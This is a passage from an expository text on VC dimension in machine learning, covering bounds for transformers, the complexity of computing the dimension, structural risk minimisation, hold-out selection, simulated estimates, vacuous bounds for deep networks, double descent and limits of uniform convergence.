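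Softmax is harder to analyse because it can imitate a sigmoid, which brings back the problem with exponentials. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a softmax transformer of fixed size is at most of order n⁴. Attention needs an exponential for each pair of the n positions, so there are order n² exponentials, and the bound from Khovanskii's theorem grows with the square of that number.

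Their lower limit is of order n. It comes from sequences of zeros and ones, and rules that depend only on how many ones a sequence contains. This count can be any whole number from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 possible counts. Dooley and colleagues build one transformer that can follow any such rule, given a suitable position encoding (a set of numbers that marks each position in the sequence). By changing the encoding, Anna can match any labels that Boris gives to n + 1 sequences with different counts. This construction stores the labels in the position encoding, whereas Yang and colleagues keep the encoding fixed. The true growth lies somewhere between n and n⁴, but nobody yet knows where.

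The upper limit also shows that softmax transformers of fixed size cannot do some tasks. With six symbols instead of two, there are order n⁵ possible combinations of counts, so the class of all rules that depend only on the counts has a VC dimension of order n⁵. For long enough inputs this is more than n⁴, so no softmax transformer of fixed size can express all of these rules, even if its weights have infinitely many digits.

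The limit for hard attention allows W, L and n all to vary, while the order-n⁴ result fixes the number of layers, the number of attention heads in each layer and the width. The constant in the order-n⁴ result depends on all three, so the result doesn't show how d changes as layers are added, and it gives no number for any particular n. Both transformer results assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. In a model with b-bit weights and a fixed position encoding, d is at most bW, however long the input is.

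### Computing the dimension of a finite class

For a small finite class, a computer can find the VC dimension d by trying every set of points. In one example, the points are four papayas, A, B, C and D, in order of softness, and the class has six classifiers. Five are one-sided thresholds, which accept no papayas, {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} or all four. The sixth accepts only C and D. Shattering three points takes at least eight classifiers, so d is at most 2. On A and C, the thresholds produce "no, no", "yes, no" and "yes, yes", and the sixth classifier produces "no, yes". The class therefore shatters this pair, so d = 2.

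The search can start with single points and stop at the first size for which the class shatters no set. With 1,000 papayas and a million classifiers, it checks at most about 41 billion sets of four if d is 3. But d could be as high as 19, and there are about 7 × 10^39 sets of 19 papayas. If N is the size of the table that lists every classifier's label for every point, the search takes time of order N^(log N), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^N.

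In 1996 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that this problem is complete for a complexity class they named LOGNP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the VC dimension would give one for every problem in LOGNP. The problem is unlikely to be NP-complete, because then every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

Most classes of practical interest are too large for a table, but a short program or circuit can describe them by taking a classifier's number and a point and returning the label. A neural network with stored weights is an example. Whether d is at least k is then a question of the same form as the game between Anna and Boris: do there exist k points such that, for every labelling, there exists a classifier that produces it? Marcus Schaefer proved in 1999 that this problem is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains the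 problems that alternate "there exists", "for every" and "there exists" in this way. NP problems need only the first "there exists".

Elchanan Mossel and Christopher Umans proved that, for classes described by circuits, even approximating d within any fixed factor below 2 is hard for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Approximating it within a factor of 2 is easier, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known. For real networks, people therefore use bounds like those above or estimate the dimension by simulation.

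### What the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some of the hardness results for tables relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which has turned out to be false. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs time 2^(cv) in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had disproved the hypothesis. A day later Anthropic (2026) published a disproof by an internal Claude model in *A 2^o(v) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Its algorithm uses no randomness and also counts the solutions.

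In 2017, Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein assumed the version of ETH that also covers randomised algorithms and showed that no algorithm can be much faster than the quasi-polynomial search, even one that only approximates d within a constant factor. A deterministic algorithm refutes that version of ETH too, so their conclusion no longer has a proof.

In 2022 Manurangsi proved a stronger result, that under either of two assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate d within a factor that grows more slowly than log N. This is almost the worst possible result, because d is at most log₂|H|, so always guessing 1 is already within a factor of about log N when d is at least 1. The first assumption, Gap-ETH, is that it takes exponential time even to distinguish 3-SAT problems with a solution from those where every choice violates a fixed share of the conditions. A fast algorithm for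 3-SAT can make this distinction, so Gap-ETH is false as well. The second assumption concerns finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. The disproof of ETH does not contradict this assumption, so the result still holds under it.

The results of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, Schaefer, and Mossel and Umans do not assume ETH, so a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the exact dimension of classes described by circuits would still imply P = NP. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not imply P = NP, because a running time can grow more slowly than every 2^(cv) and still faster than any polynomial.

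The disproof removes a reason to believe that the quasi-polynomial search is close to the fastest possible, but it does not provide a faster one. It also makes no difference to solving 3-SAT in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

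## Choosing between model classes with the VC bound

A class with a larger VC dimension can usually fit the training data better, but the VC bound adds a larger margin to its training error. In 1974, Vapnik and Chervonenkis published structural risk minimisation (SRM), a rule for choosing a class by weighing these two effects against each other.

### How structural risk minimisation works

Franc writes SRM as an algorithm with four steps:

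1. Before seeing the data, fix a sequence of nested classes, each containing the one before it.
2. Run ERM in each class.
3. To each training error, add the margin that the VC bound gives for that class.
4. Return the fitted classifier with the smallest sum.

Each sum is an upper limit on a true error, so SRM returns the classifier with the lowest guaranteed error. For all the limits to hold at once, SRM has to divide the failure probability δ among the classes. With four classes, each can get δ/4. Nowak (2009), in *Applications of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theory*, gives the k-th class δ/2^k. These shares never add up to more than δ, so the sequence can be infinite, and the k-th margin grows only slightly, because ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/δ) + k·ln 2. A learner can then use polynomials of every degree, even though together they have infinite VC dimension.

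With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that SRM returns satisfies

true error ≤ minimum over k of ( lowest true error in class k + 2 × margin of class k )

SRM therefore has nearly the same guarantee as a learner who knew in advance which class offers the best balance. But this is weaker than PAC learnability, because the number of examples needed depends on how late in the sequence a good classifier first appears, which the learner doesn't know.

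### Four polynomial degrees

Suppose a gently curved boundary separates tasty papayas from bad ones on the chart of colour and softness, with a few fruits on the wrong side. The newcomer fits polynomials of degree 1 to 4, which have VC dimensions 3, 6, 10 and 15. The table uses the later form of the bound, with δ = 0.05 split equally among the four classes. The training errors are the same for both sample sizes to keep the comparison simple.

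| Degree | d | Training error | Margin, m = 1,000 | Sum, m = 1,000 | Sum, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9.0% | 16.8 | 25.8% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 5.0% | 21.6 | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 10 | 4.8% | 26.2 | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 15 | 4.5% | 30.7 | 35.2% | 15.8% |

With 1,000 papayas, SRM returns the straight line, because degree 2 lowers the training error by 4 points but raises the margin by 4.8. If the true errors are close to the training errors, the newcomer makes almost twice as many mistakes as necessary. SRM switches to degree 2 at just under 1,600 papayas. With the larger constants in Franc's slides, it would need more than 40,000 to switch.

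Only the differences between the margins affect the choice, because adding the same amount to every sum doesn't change their order. A bound can therefore rank the classes well even when it is too loose to be informative about the true error. But multiplying all the margins by a constant also multiplies their differences, so a bound with large constants biases the choice towards classes that are too simple.

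### Comparison with a hold-out set

A learner can also choose a class without knowing any VC dimension, by training a classifier from each class on part of the data and keeping the one with the fewest errors on the rest. This is the simplest form of cross-validation. *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) compared it with Vapnik's rule on a problem where every true error could be calculated exactly.

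Each example was a random number between 0 and 1. The true rule divided this range into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels, and noise flipped each training label with probability 0.2. The d-th class contained all rules that change label at most d times, and a fast algorithm found the lowest training error in each class. Kearns and colleagues tested three ways to choose d, with up to 3,000 examples:

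- Vapnik's rule, in a version based on the relative deviation bound but without its logarithm. It minimises training error + (d/m)·(1 + √(1 + training error·m/d)).
- Minimum description length, which picks the rule that gives the shortest description of the training labels, counting both the rule's label changes and its list of errors.
- A hold-out set of 10% of the examples.

They left out the logarithm because the original rule was not competitive. In a rough calculation for 2,000 examples, the penalty with the logarithm is about 0.55 for d = 100, and adding a training error of about 0.2 gives 0.75. A classifier that gives every number the same label has a training error of about 0.5 and a penalty of about 0.05, for a total of 0.55. The original rule would therefore choose this classifier, which is no better than guessing, instead of one with the right number of intervals.

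None of the three methods was best at every sample size. Even without the logarithm, Vapnik's rule chose too few intervals at first, about 40 with 500 examples, and reached 100 at about 1,500. Description length chose too many intervals and fitted the noise, with about 650 at 2,000 examples, but it still had the lowest true error below about 1,000 examples. Vapnik's rule was best from there to about 2,500, and beyond that all three performed about equally well. The hold-out method was never the best, but it stayed close to the better of the other two at every sample size and clearly beat each of them at the sizes where that method did badly.

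Kearns and colleagues then halved the penalty in Vapnik's rule. This lowered the error on small samples, but on larger ones the rule now fitted the noise, and it needed more data than the description length rule to return to 100 intervals.

One artificial problem can't show which method is better in general, but two of their theorems support the same conclusion. The first covers any rule that, like Vapnik's, uses only the training error and the ratio d/m. They construct two problems and show that every such rule does badly on at least one of them, by an amount that does not shrink as m grows. In one problem, every true label is "no", and the training error falls steadily with d only because the more flexible classes fit the noise. In the other, the training error stays flat until d reaches half the sample size, when the class first contains a good classifier. A penalty light enough for the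 second problem leads to overfitting in the first. The hold-out method does well on both because it measures errors on new examples.

The other theorem compares the hold-out method with any method that chooses among the same classes. If the learner holds out a share γ of the m examples, its true error is at most the error the other method would reach with (1 − γ)m examples, plus a term of order √(ln(m/δ)/(γm)). The hold-out method can therefore do much worse only if the held-out examples would have made a large difference to training, or if there are too few to compare the classifiers. In *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, Kearns tested different shares on the intervals problem with 5,000 examples and 30% noise. Holding out about 10% was nearly optimal whether the true rule had 10, 100 or 500 intervals. With 10 intervals, any share from 10% to 50% worked about equally well.

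### Adjusting the constants

Vladimir Cherkassky, an engineer who has also worked with Vapnik, defends the use of the bound for choosing a class. In his view, the theory gives the right form for the penalty, but its constants describe the worst case, so users should set them by experience. For regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a label, he and Filip Mulier recommend multiplying the mean squared training error by

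1 / ( 1 − √( p − p·ln p + ln m/(2m) ) ), where p = d/m

If the newcomer learned to predict a sweetness score from 1,000 papayas, a degree-2 polynomial would need to lower the squared training error by only about 5% to replace a linear formula.

In 2003 Cherkassky and Yunqian Ma compared this rule with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), two standard rules that penalise the number of parameters. On all their data sets, the models it chose predicted better than those chosen by AIC and about as well as those chosen by BIC. They were responding to a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman that had reported poor results for SRM. Cherkassky and Ma attributed those results partly to inaccurate values of the VC dimension.

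These results support the adjusted formula as a practical rule for regression, but it is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the error. The halved penalty in the intervals problem also shows that the same constant can help at one sample size and hurt at another.

### Estimating the dimension by simulation

SRM needs a value of d for every class, and for many classes there is no formula. In 1994 Vapnik, Esther Levin and Yann LeCun proposed estimating it by experiment. A flexible class contains classifiers that do well on one random sample and badly on another, and the largest such difference depends on d. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, describe the procedure:

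1. Simulate 2s labelled examples and split them into two halves of size s.
2. Reverse every label in the second half.
3. Train a classifier from the class on all 2s examples together.
4. Restore the original labels and record the difference between the classifier's error rates on the two halves.
5. Repeat this many times for several values of s, and average the differences for each s.

The reversed labels let ordinary training find the largest difference. An error on a reversed label is a correct answer on the original one, so a classifier with the fewest errors in step 3 has the largest excess of second-half error rate over first-half error rate of any classifier in the class.

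The last step is to find the d whose curve best fits the averages. With r = s/d, the curve is

Φ(r) = 0.16·( (ln(2r) + 1)/(r − 0.149) )·( 1 + √( 1 + 1.2·(r − 0.149)/(ln(2r) + 1) ) )

for r of at least 1/2, and 1 for smaller r. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun chose the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically. If halves of 100 examples differ by 0.29 on average, the curve gives d = 20, and if they differ by 0.19, it gives d = 10. In their tests the method recovered the known dimension of linear classifiers.

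An estimate can be too low, which makes it unsafe to put directly into the VC bound. McDonald and colleagues therefore limit the probability that it misses d by more than t:

P( |estimate − d| > t ) ≤ 13·exp( −N·c·t² / 36,864 )

Here N is the total number of simulated fits, and c depends on how steeply the curve changes with d. The theorem requires a known upper limit on d, and t must not be too small for the given N. The learner can then use the estimate plus t in place of d, and add this probability to the bound's own failure probability. Shalizi (2011), in *Why Think, When You Can Do the Experiment?*, describes t as a comparatively small safety margin that shrinks with more simulation. But the constants are so large that, if d is at most 20 and every half has 100 examples, the formula requires nearly three billion fits to guarantee an estimate within 1 of d with 95% confidence.

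The guarantee also assumes that the simulated differences scatter around the curve for the true d. Whether they do depends on the data and the training method. The simulation uses typical points, not the most favourable ones, so it would underestimate the dimension of straight lines on the island where all papayas lie on one line in the chart. The estimate is also too low if training fails to find the lowest error in step 3, which can happen with neural networks.

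### Choosing a class by its estimated dimension

Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, suggest that the 1994 method was not more widely used because its estimates were too unstable. Their version, for regression, draws samples with replacement from the real data, fits a model to each half, and compares each model's errors on the other half. They then choose the class whose number of coefficients is closest to its estimated dimension.

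In simulations with 400 or 600 examples, the estimate for the correct class was within 2 of the true number when the correct linear model had 15, 30, 40 or 50 terms. With 60 terms, the estimate was 50 from 600 examples and 57 from 700. The choice of half-sample sizes affected the estimate even with 2,000 examples. Sizes from 500 to 2,000 gave 59, sizes from 100 to 700 gave 56, and sizes from 75 to 600 gave 50. Mpoudeu and Clarke recommend spreading the sizes over the whole range up to the number of examples, with more of them in the upper half.

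They also tested the method on real data:

- For the winning speeds of 103 Tours de France, the estimate was 4. This pointed to a model with the year, the distance and their squares, which AIC and cross-validation also chose. Two rules that added a VC penalty to the training error chose a fifth term as well.
- For the ages of 4,177 abalone, a type of shellfish, the estimate was 8 or 9, and the method chose all seven available measurements. AIC, BIC and cross-validation did the same.
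- For wheat yields at Lincoln, Nebraska, in 1999, the estimate was 7. BIC chose one term and cross-validation three. The seven-term model had a cross-validation error about 5% higher than the three-term one.

Mpoudeu and Clarke argue that the seven-term wheat model is better for identifying the true relationship, and the three-term one for prediction. But the wheat results cast doubt on whether the method measures VC dimension. A linear model with q coefficients has dimension q whatever the data, yet the estimate was 7 for every class from 1 to 18 coefficients. In the simulations, when a class had too few terms, the estimate equalled the smallest half-sample size. The estimate may help to find a suitable model for a data set, but it is not the VC dimension of the class and can't replace d in a bound.

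### Does this justify preferring simpler hypotheses?

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer simpler hypotheses. SRM appears to give it a mathematical basis, because a classifier from a later class has to fit the data better to be chosen. Sterkenburg defends a version of this claim in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. He argues that a learner who wants guarantees about true error has a reason to trade some fit for simplicity, but not that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

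His argument compares SRM with running ERM on the largest class. One of his examples has 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The margin in SRM's guarantee is about 44% smaller than ERM's if the best classifier is already in the 25th class, and about 2% larger if it appears only in the 100th. SRM can therefore improve the guarantee much more than it can worsen it, and the learner doesn't have to assume that the truth is simple. The learner also gets a warning if the sequence was badly chosen, because SRM then returns either a classifier with a high training error or one from a late class.

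Critics reply that capacity is not the same as simplicity. The sine classifiers have one parameter and look simple, but their VC dimension is infinite. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni therefore say that SRM balances fit against "something else". Sterkenburg answers that capacity is a reasonable measure of simplicity, because a class with low capacity can fit fewer patterns and capacity, unlike the number of parameters, does not depend on how we describe the class.

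This answer works only for classes, and Occam's razor is usually about individual hypotheses. A class whose only member is a polynomial of degree 50 has VC dimension 0. If the newcomer put this class first in the sequence and added the straight lines in the second, SRM would penalise the complicated curve less than any line. The theory requires only that the newcomer choose the order before seeing the data, so it gives no reason to put lines before curves.

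The philosopher John Norton concludes that a preference for simplicity stands in for facts about the subject, and that ordering the classes helps only if the order matches those facts. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues reached a related result in 2022 when they compared sample-size bounds for choosing between a simple and a complex class. They found that SRM had the better bound when the truth was in the simple class, and ERM when it was in the complex one. Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees depend on the chosen sequence, but claims that using some sequence is still sensible for a learner who doesn't know which case applies.

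The hold-out method weakens even this claim. Kearns proved that, for every candidate class, the true error of the classifier it selects is at most the lowest true error in that class, plus a VC margin for the examples used in training and a small term for the test. This is the same kind of guarantee as SRM's, but the hold-out method chooses between the fitted classifiers only by their error on the held-out examples, with no penalty for complexity. The candidates still have to include classes of low capacity, because only those have small margins when data are scarce.

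## Why the bound is loose, and empty for large networks

A bound that is several times too large can still pick a good polynomial degree, because only the differences between the margins affect the choice. But predicting how often a fitted classifier will err requires the margin itself to be small. For yes/no labels, an upper limit of 50% or more on the true error doesn't guarantee that the classifier beats random guessing, and theorists call such a bound vacuous.

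With no training errors and 95% confidence, the later form of the bound drops below 50% for straight lines once there are 77 papayas. For classes with a large VC dimension d, getting below 50% takes about 18 examples per unit of d. The ReLU network that can store 100,000 labels in 11,090 weights has a VC dimension of at least 100,000, so it would need at least 1.8 million examples. If a class can label the training and ghost samples together in all 2^(2m) ways, the margin is about 118 percentage points, however large m is.

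### Five sources of looseness

Bottou (2014), in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, lists five reasons why the bound is so much larger than the gaps people observe. In the order of the proof, they are:

1. The proof bounds the largest gap in the whole class, although the learner uses only the fitted classifier. Most of the class consists of classifiers that no sensible method would return. Bottou suggests that networks often do well because their training is poor at optimisation and cannot move far from the initial weights.
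2. The proof replaces the true error with the error on a ghost sample, which also varies by chance. For a class with a single classifier and 10,000 examples, the later form gives a margin of 2.1 points, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.4.
3. The union bound counts the failure probability of every labelling in full, although similar labellings tend to fail together.
4. The growth function takes the largest number of labellings on any sample. Real papayas may be arranged so that the class can produce far fewer.
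5. The Sauer-Shelah lemma replaces the growth function with a limit that depends only on d and m, and many classes stay well below that limit.

For straight lines and 10,000 papayas, we can calculate how much the last two add to the margin. The later form gives a margin of 5.8 points. It allows for 6 × 10^12 labellings of the 20,000 points in the two samples, but lines can produce only about 4 × 10^8, and using this number lowers the margin to 4.9 points. On the island where all papayas lie on one straight line in the chart, lines produce only 40,000 labellings, which lowers the margin to 3.9 points.

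These two corrections reduce the margin only modestly, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of labellings. They don't reduce it at all for a network that can produce every labelling of the sample.

### A test on handwritten digits

Bottou measured how loose the bound is for LeNet-5, a network with 60,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. He split 1,000 MNIST images at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing. He did this 1,000 times, training the network from the same initial weights each time. The median training error was 7.5% and the median test error was 14%.

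Since the test half is a real second sample, the calculation needs no ghost sample, which removes the second source of looseness. Call the list of images that a trained network gets wrong its error list. If N error lists are possible and ν is the network's error rate on all 1,000 images, then on at least half of the splits

|test error − training error| ≤ 2·√( ν(1 − ν)·ln(4N)/500 )

approximately. The VC dimension of the network is clearly above 1,000, so the VC bound has to allow for all 2^1000 lists, or about 10^301. With a training error of 7.5%, this limits the median test error to 125%.

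Bottou then took N to be the number of lists that training actually produces, which removes most of the first source as well. He trained the network on 18,000 splits and got 18,000 different lists. If there were only 10^8 equally likely lists, the chance of seeing no repeat would be about 20%, so N is probably larger than that. With N = 10^8, the formula gives a test error of about 22%, within a factor of two of the observed 14%. It would match the observed errors if N were 62. Because 10^8 is only a lower limit on N, the 22% is an illustration and not a guarantee. With N = 10^20, the formula would give 32%.

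The union bound accounts for much of the remaining looseness. Two error lists typically differed on about 75 of the 1,000 images, whereas lists with the same number of errors in random places would differ on about 180. The lists were similar because the network got most images either right on every split or wrong on every split. Bottou therefore grouped similar lists, counted the groups instead of the lists, and added a small allowance for the differences within a group. The resulting limits were also within a factor of two of the observed test error, and they didn't depend on guessing N.

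Such a calculation can't replace a test set, because it uses the labels of all 1,000 images and takes thousands of training runs. Bottou accepts this criticism and presents the work as a way to understand where the bound loses accuracy.

*On the Practical Applicability of VC Dimension Bounds* (Holden and Niranjan, 1995) tested whether the bounds could be used to decide how many examples to collect. The task was recognising vowels from formant frequencies, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. The early VC results required impractically large samples. Newer results that took the training algorithm into account gave much more usable numbers, but still had "significant shortcomings".

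### Networks that fit random labels

A 2016 experiment persuaded many researchers that tightening the VC bound would not be enough. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. With the true labels, all four networks in the table made no training errors.

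| Network | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 14% | 0% | 90% |
| Small AlexNet | 24% | 0.2% | 90% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 49% | 0.7% | 89% |

With ten categories, random guessing gives a test error of 90%. Fitting the random labels took only a little longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

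Suppose someone calculates a number B from the class and the sample size, and proves that the gap is at most B on 95% of samples from any source. One such source attaches random labels to photographs. The Inception network's gap on this source is 90 points, so B is at least 90 points unless the experiment happened to use one of the other 5% of samples. With true labels the class and the sample size are the same, so B is too, but the gap is only 14 points. A number that depends only on the class and the sample size therefore can't explain why the network generalises with true labels but not with random ones.

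The training method and the photographs were also the same in both cases, so including them in the calculation of B would not help. An explanation has to use the labels or the fitted classifier. With two categories instead of ten, the same argument puts B at 50 points or more, so every bound that uses neither the labels nor the fitted classifier is vacuous.

The experiment does not contradict the VC bound, which was vacuous and therefore true in both cases. Networks were already known to have a large VC dimension, but that only means that the class shatters some large set, which might look nothing like real data. The experiment shows that ordinary training can fit random labels on ordinary photographs. Replacing the worst possible sample with the actual one would therefore barely tighten the bound, even though it would remove the fourth source of looseness.

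Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2m + n weights can produce every labelling of any m different inputs of length n. Their construction uses n weights to define a direction along which no two inputs have the same position, and orders the inputs along it. The thresholds of the m hidden units are set so that each input activates one more unit than the input before it. The output weight of that extra unit can then be set to give the input its label without affecting the earlier ones. For 10,000 papayas with two measurements each, 20,002 weights are enough.

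Regularisation, meaning any device that discourages complicated fits, could shrink the class in practice. But Inception and the simpler networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay, a common form of regularisation that penalises large weights, although AlexNet did not. Turning weight decay off raised Inception's test error on the true labels by less than half a percentage point.

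### Double descent

As a learner moves to larger classes, the training error falls and the VC margin rises. This suggests that the true error falls and then rises in a U shape. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that for several methods the error then falls again, a pattern they named double descent.

One experiment used N random features to classify images of digits. Each feature is a function of the image, chosen at random before training, and training only sets the features' weights. With 10,000 training images, the test error first fell as N increased, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000. At this point, called the interpolation threshold, there are just enough weights to fit every training label exactly, and the fitted classifier was useless on new images. As N increased further, the test error fell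 below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

At the threshold, essentially one choice of weights fits the data, so the method must use it even if the function swings wildly between the training examples. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many choices fit, and the method takes the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). More features make smaller norms possible, and these usually give smoother functions. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, the norm, adjusted for the number of features, fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

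The VC dimension of a linear yes/no rule on N features is N + 1, so the VC margin rises with N both below and above the threshold. Structural risk minimisation would therefore stop increasing N long before the second descent.

Loog, Viering and colleagues point out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) that earlier researchers had already found double descent in theory and in experiments with linear classifiers. The pattern also doesn't apply to every large network. Belkin and colleagues estimated that reaching the threshold on ImageNet may take about a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks had. They suggested that the U-shaped curve is the better guide for networks below the threshold.

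Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks, and found that they had increased the number of parameters in two different ways. For decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree, then averaged more and more trees once that tree could grow no further. Adding leaves gives the usual U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees only lowers the error. The second descent starts wherever the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, so switching earlier moves the peak or removes it.

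For linear regression, the switch is implicit in the method. Past the threshold, the solution with the smallest norm is the same as ordinary regression on m combinations of the features, where m is the number of training examples. Adding features improves these combinations, but their number stays at m. When Curth and colleagues plotted the test error against the effective number of parameters used on new examples, the curves became U-shaped again. On this account, larger models still overfit, but the raw number of parameters, which equals the VC dimension for a linear rule, is a poor measure of size.

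### Using the norm instead of the number of weights

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that VC theory fully explains the second descent once we use the right dimension. For a linear rule with weights w on N features, and examples inside a sphere of radius 1, they use

d ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1

where ‖w‖ is the norm. With few features N sets the limit. With many features the norm does, and it falls as more are added. They put this into the relative deviation bound with adjusted constants, which for zero training error gives

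true error ≤ (3d/m)·( ln(m/d) + 1 )

They tested the formula on images of the digits 5 and 8, using 800 for training and 2,000 for testing. The calculated curve had both descents and roughly the right shape. With 2,000 random features, ‖w‖² was 3.3. Setting d to 3.3 in the formula gives 8.0%, while the measured test error was 3.7%. For a network of the same width that also learned its features, they used the norm of the output weights. ‖w‖² was then 2.3, which gives 5.9%, while the measured test error was 3.1%.

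These numbers are far from vacuous, but they are not VC bounds in the sense of the theorem. Doubling w leaves every label unchanged, so a limit on the norm does not restrict which labellings linear rules can produce, only which they can produce with every score at least 1 away from zero. The largest number of points that a class can shatter in this stricter sense is its fat-shattering dimension, and Lee and Cherkassky mention that their formula is widely known by that name. The norm also comes from the fitted classifier, whereas the theorem requires a class fixed before the data are seen. Structural risk minimisation over classes with increasing limits on the norm can fix this second problem.

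The constants are a separate problem. Vapnik's theorem uses 4 and 2 where the formula has 3 and 1, which would raise the result from 8.0% to about 12%. Lee and Cherkassky recommend 1 and 1 for clean data, but with 5% label noise these constants put the curve below the measured error, so it was no longer an upper limit. Lee and Cherkassky also apply the method to networks only if the networks are very wide and the two categories are easy to separate.

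Still, Lee and Cherkassky identified a number that falls when the test error falls and rises when labels are noisy. It can do this because it depends on the fitted weights. They write that the VC dimension "certainly depends on SGD algorithm" (stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks). Under the standard definition, the VC dimension depends only on the class of classifiers, so part of their disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is about what the term means.

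### Ranking networks by their gaps

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if it ranked networks correctly by their generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 networks trained on two image datasets. They varied seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser. For networks that differed in only one setting, they checked whether a higher value of the measure went with a larger gap. For each setting, a measure scores 1 if it orders every pair of networks correctly and −1 if it orders every pair wrongly. Its overall score is the average over the seven settings.

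A VC bound depends on the depth and width of a network but not on the other five settings, so it scores 0 on each of those five. For example, it gives the same value to two networks that differ only in learning rate. Its overall score can be at most 2/7, or about 0.29, even if it is perfect on depth and width. It is unlikely to be perfect on width, because wider networks often have smaller gaps in practice although their VC dimension is larger, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) note in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

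Measures that use the fitted weights did not automatically do better. Jiang and colleagues found that many measures based on norms ranked the networks in the wrong order. The best measures overall were based on how much the training error changes when the weights change slightly. A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), examined worst-case rather than average performance. For each of 24 measures, it found at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

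Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found the same kind of instability in the path norm, which many consider one of the best norm-based measures. They trained a ResNet-50 network on pictures of clothing. When they switched from one common optimiser to another, the path norm on small training sets fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed.

### When uniform convergence itself fails

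Dropping every classifier that training would never return is the natural remedy for the first source of looseness, but it can fail completely. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even when the remaining classifiers all have a true error near zero, uniform convergence may guarantee nothing better than a gap of almost 100 percentage points.

Suppose each papaya comes with one useful measurement and a million irrelevant ones, and the newcomer has 1,000 training papayas. The useful measurement is slightly positive for tasty papayas and slightly negative for bad ones. The irrelevant ones are random numbers centred on zero. The newcomer sets each measurement's weight to its sum over the tasty training papayas minus its sum over the bad ones, which is what one step of gradient descent gives here. The newcomer then predicts "tasty" when the weighted sum of a papaya's measurements is positive.

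With the sizes that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the scores of a tasty papaya are:

- A new papaya scores about 4 from the useful measurement. The irrelevant ones add a random amount, typically about 1 in either direction, so the classifier errs on fewer than one new papaya in 10,000.
- A training papaya scores about 36. Its own irrelevant measurements are part of the weights, and this adds 32.
- A mirror papaya has the useful measurement of a training papaya, but every irrelevant one has the opposite sign. It scores about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets it wrong.

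For bad papayas, all the signs are reversed. So the classifier is right on the whole training sample and wrong on the whole mirror sample. Because the irrelevant measurements are symmetric around zero, the mirror sample was as likely to be drawn as the real one.

A uniform convergence guarantee with 95% confidence has to hold on a set of "good" samples with a total probability of at least 95%. On each good sample, every classifier that training returns from any good sample must have an error on that sample close to its true error. At least 90% of samples are good and have a good mirror sample. The classifier trained on such a sample has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the mirror sample, so the guarantee has to allow a gap of nearly 100 points. Pruning the class further doesn't help, because training returns the very classifiers that cause the problem.

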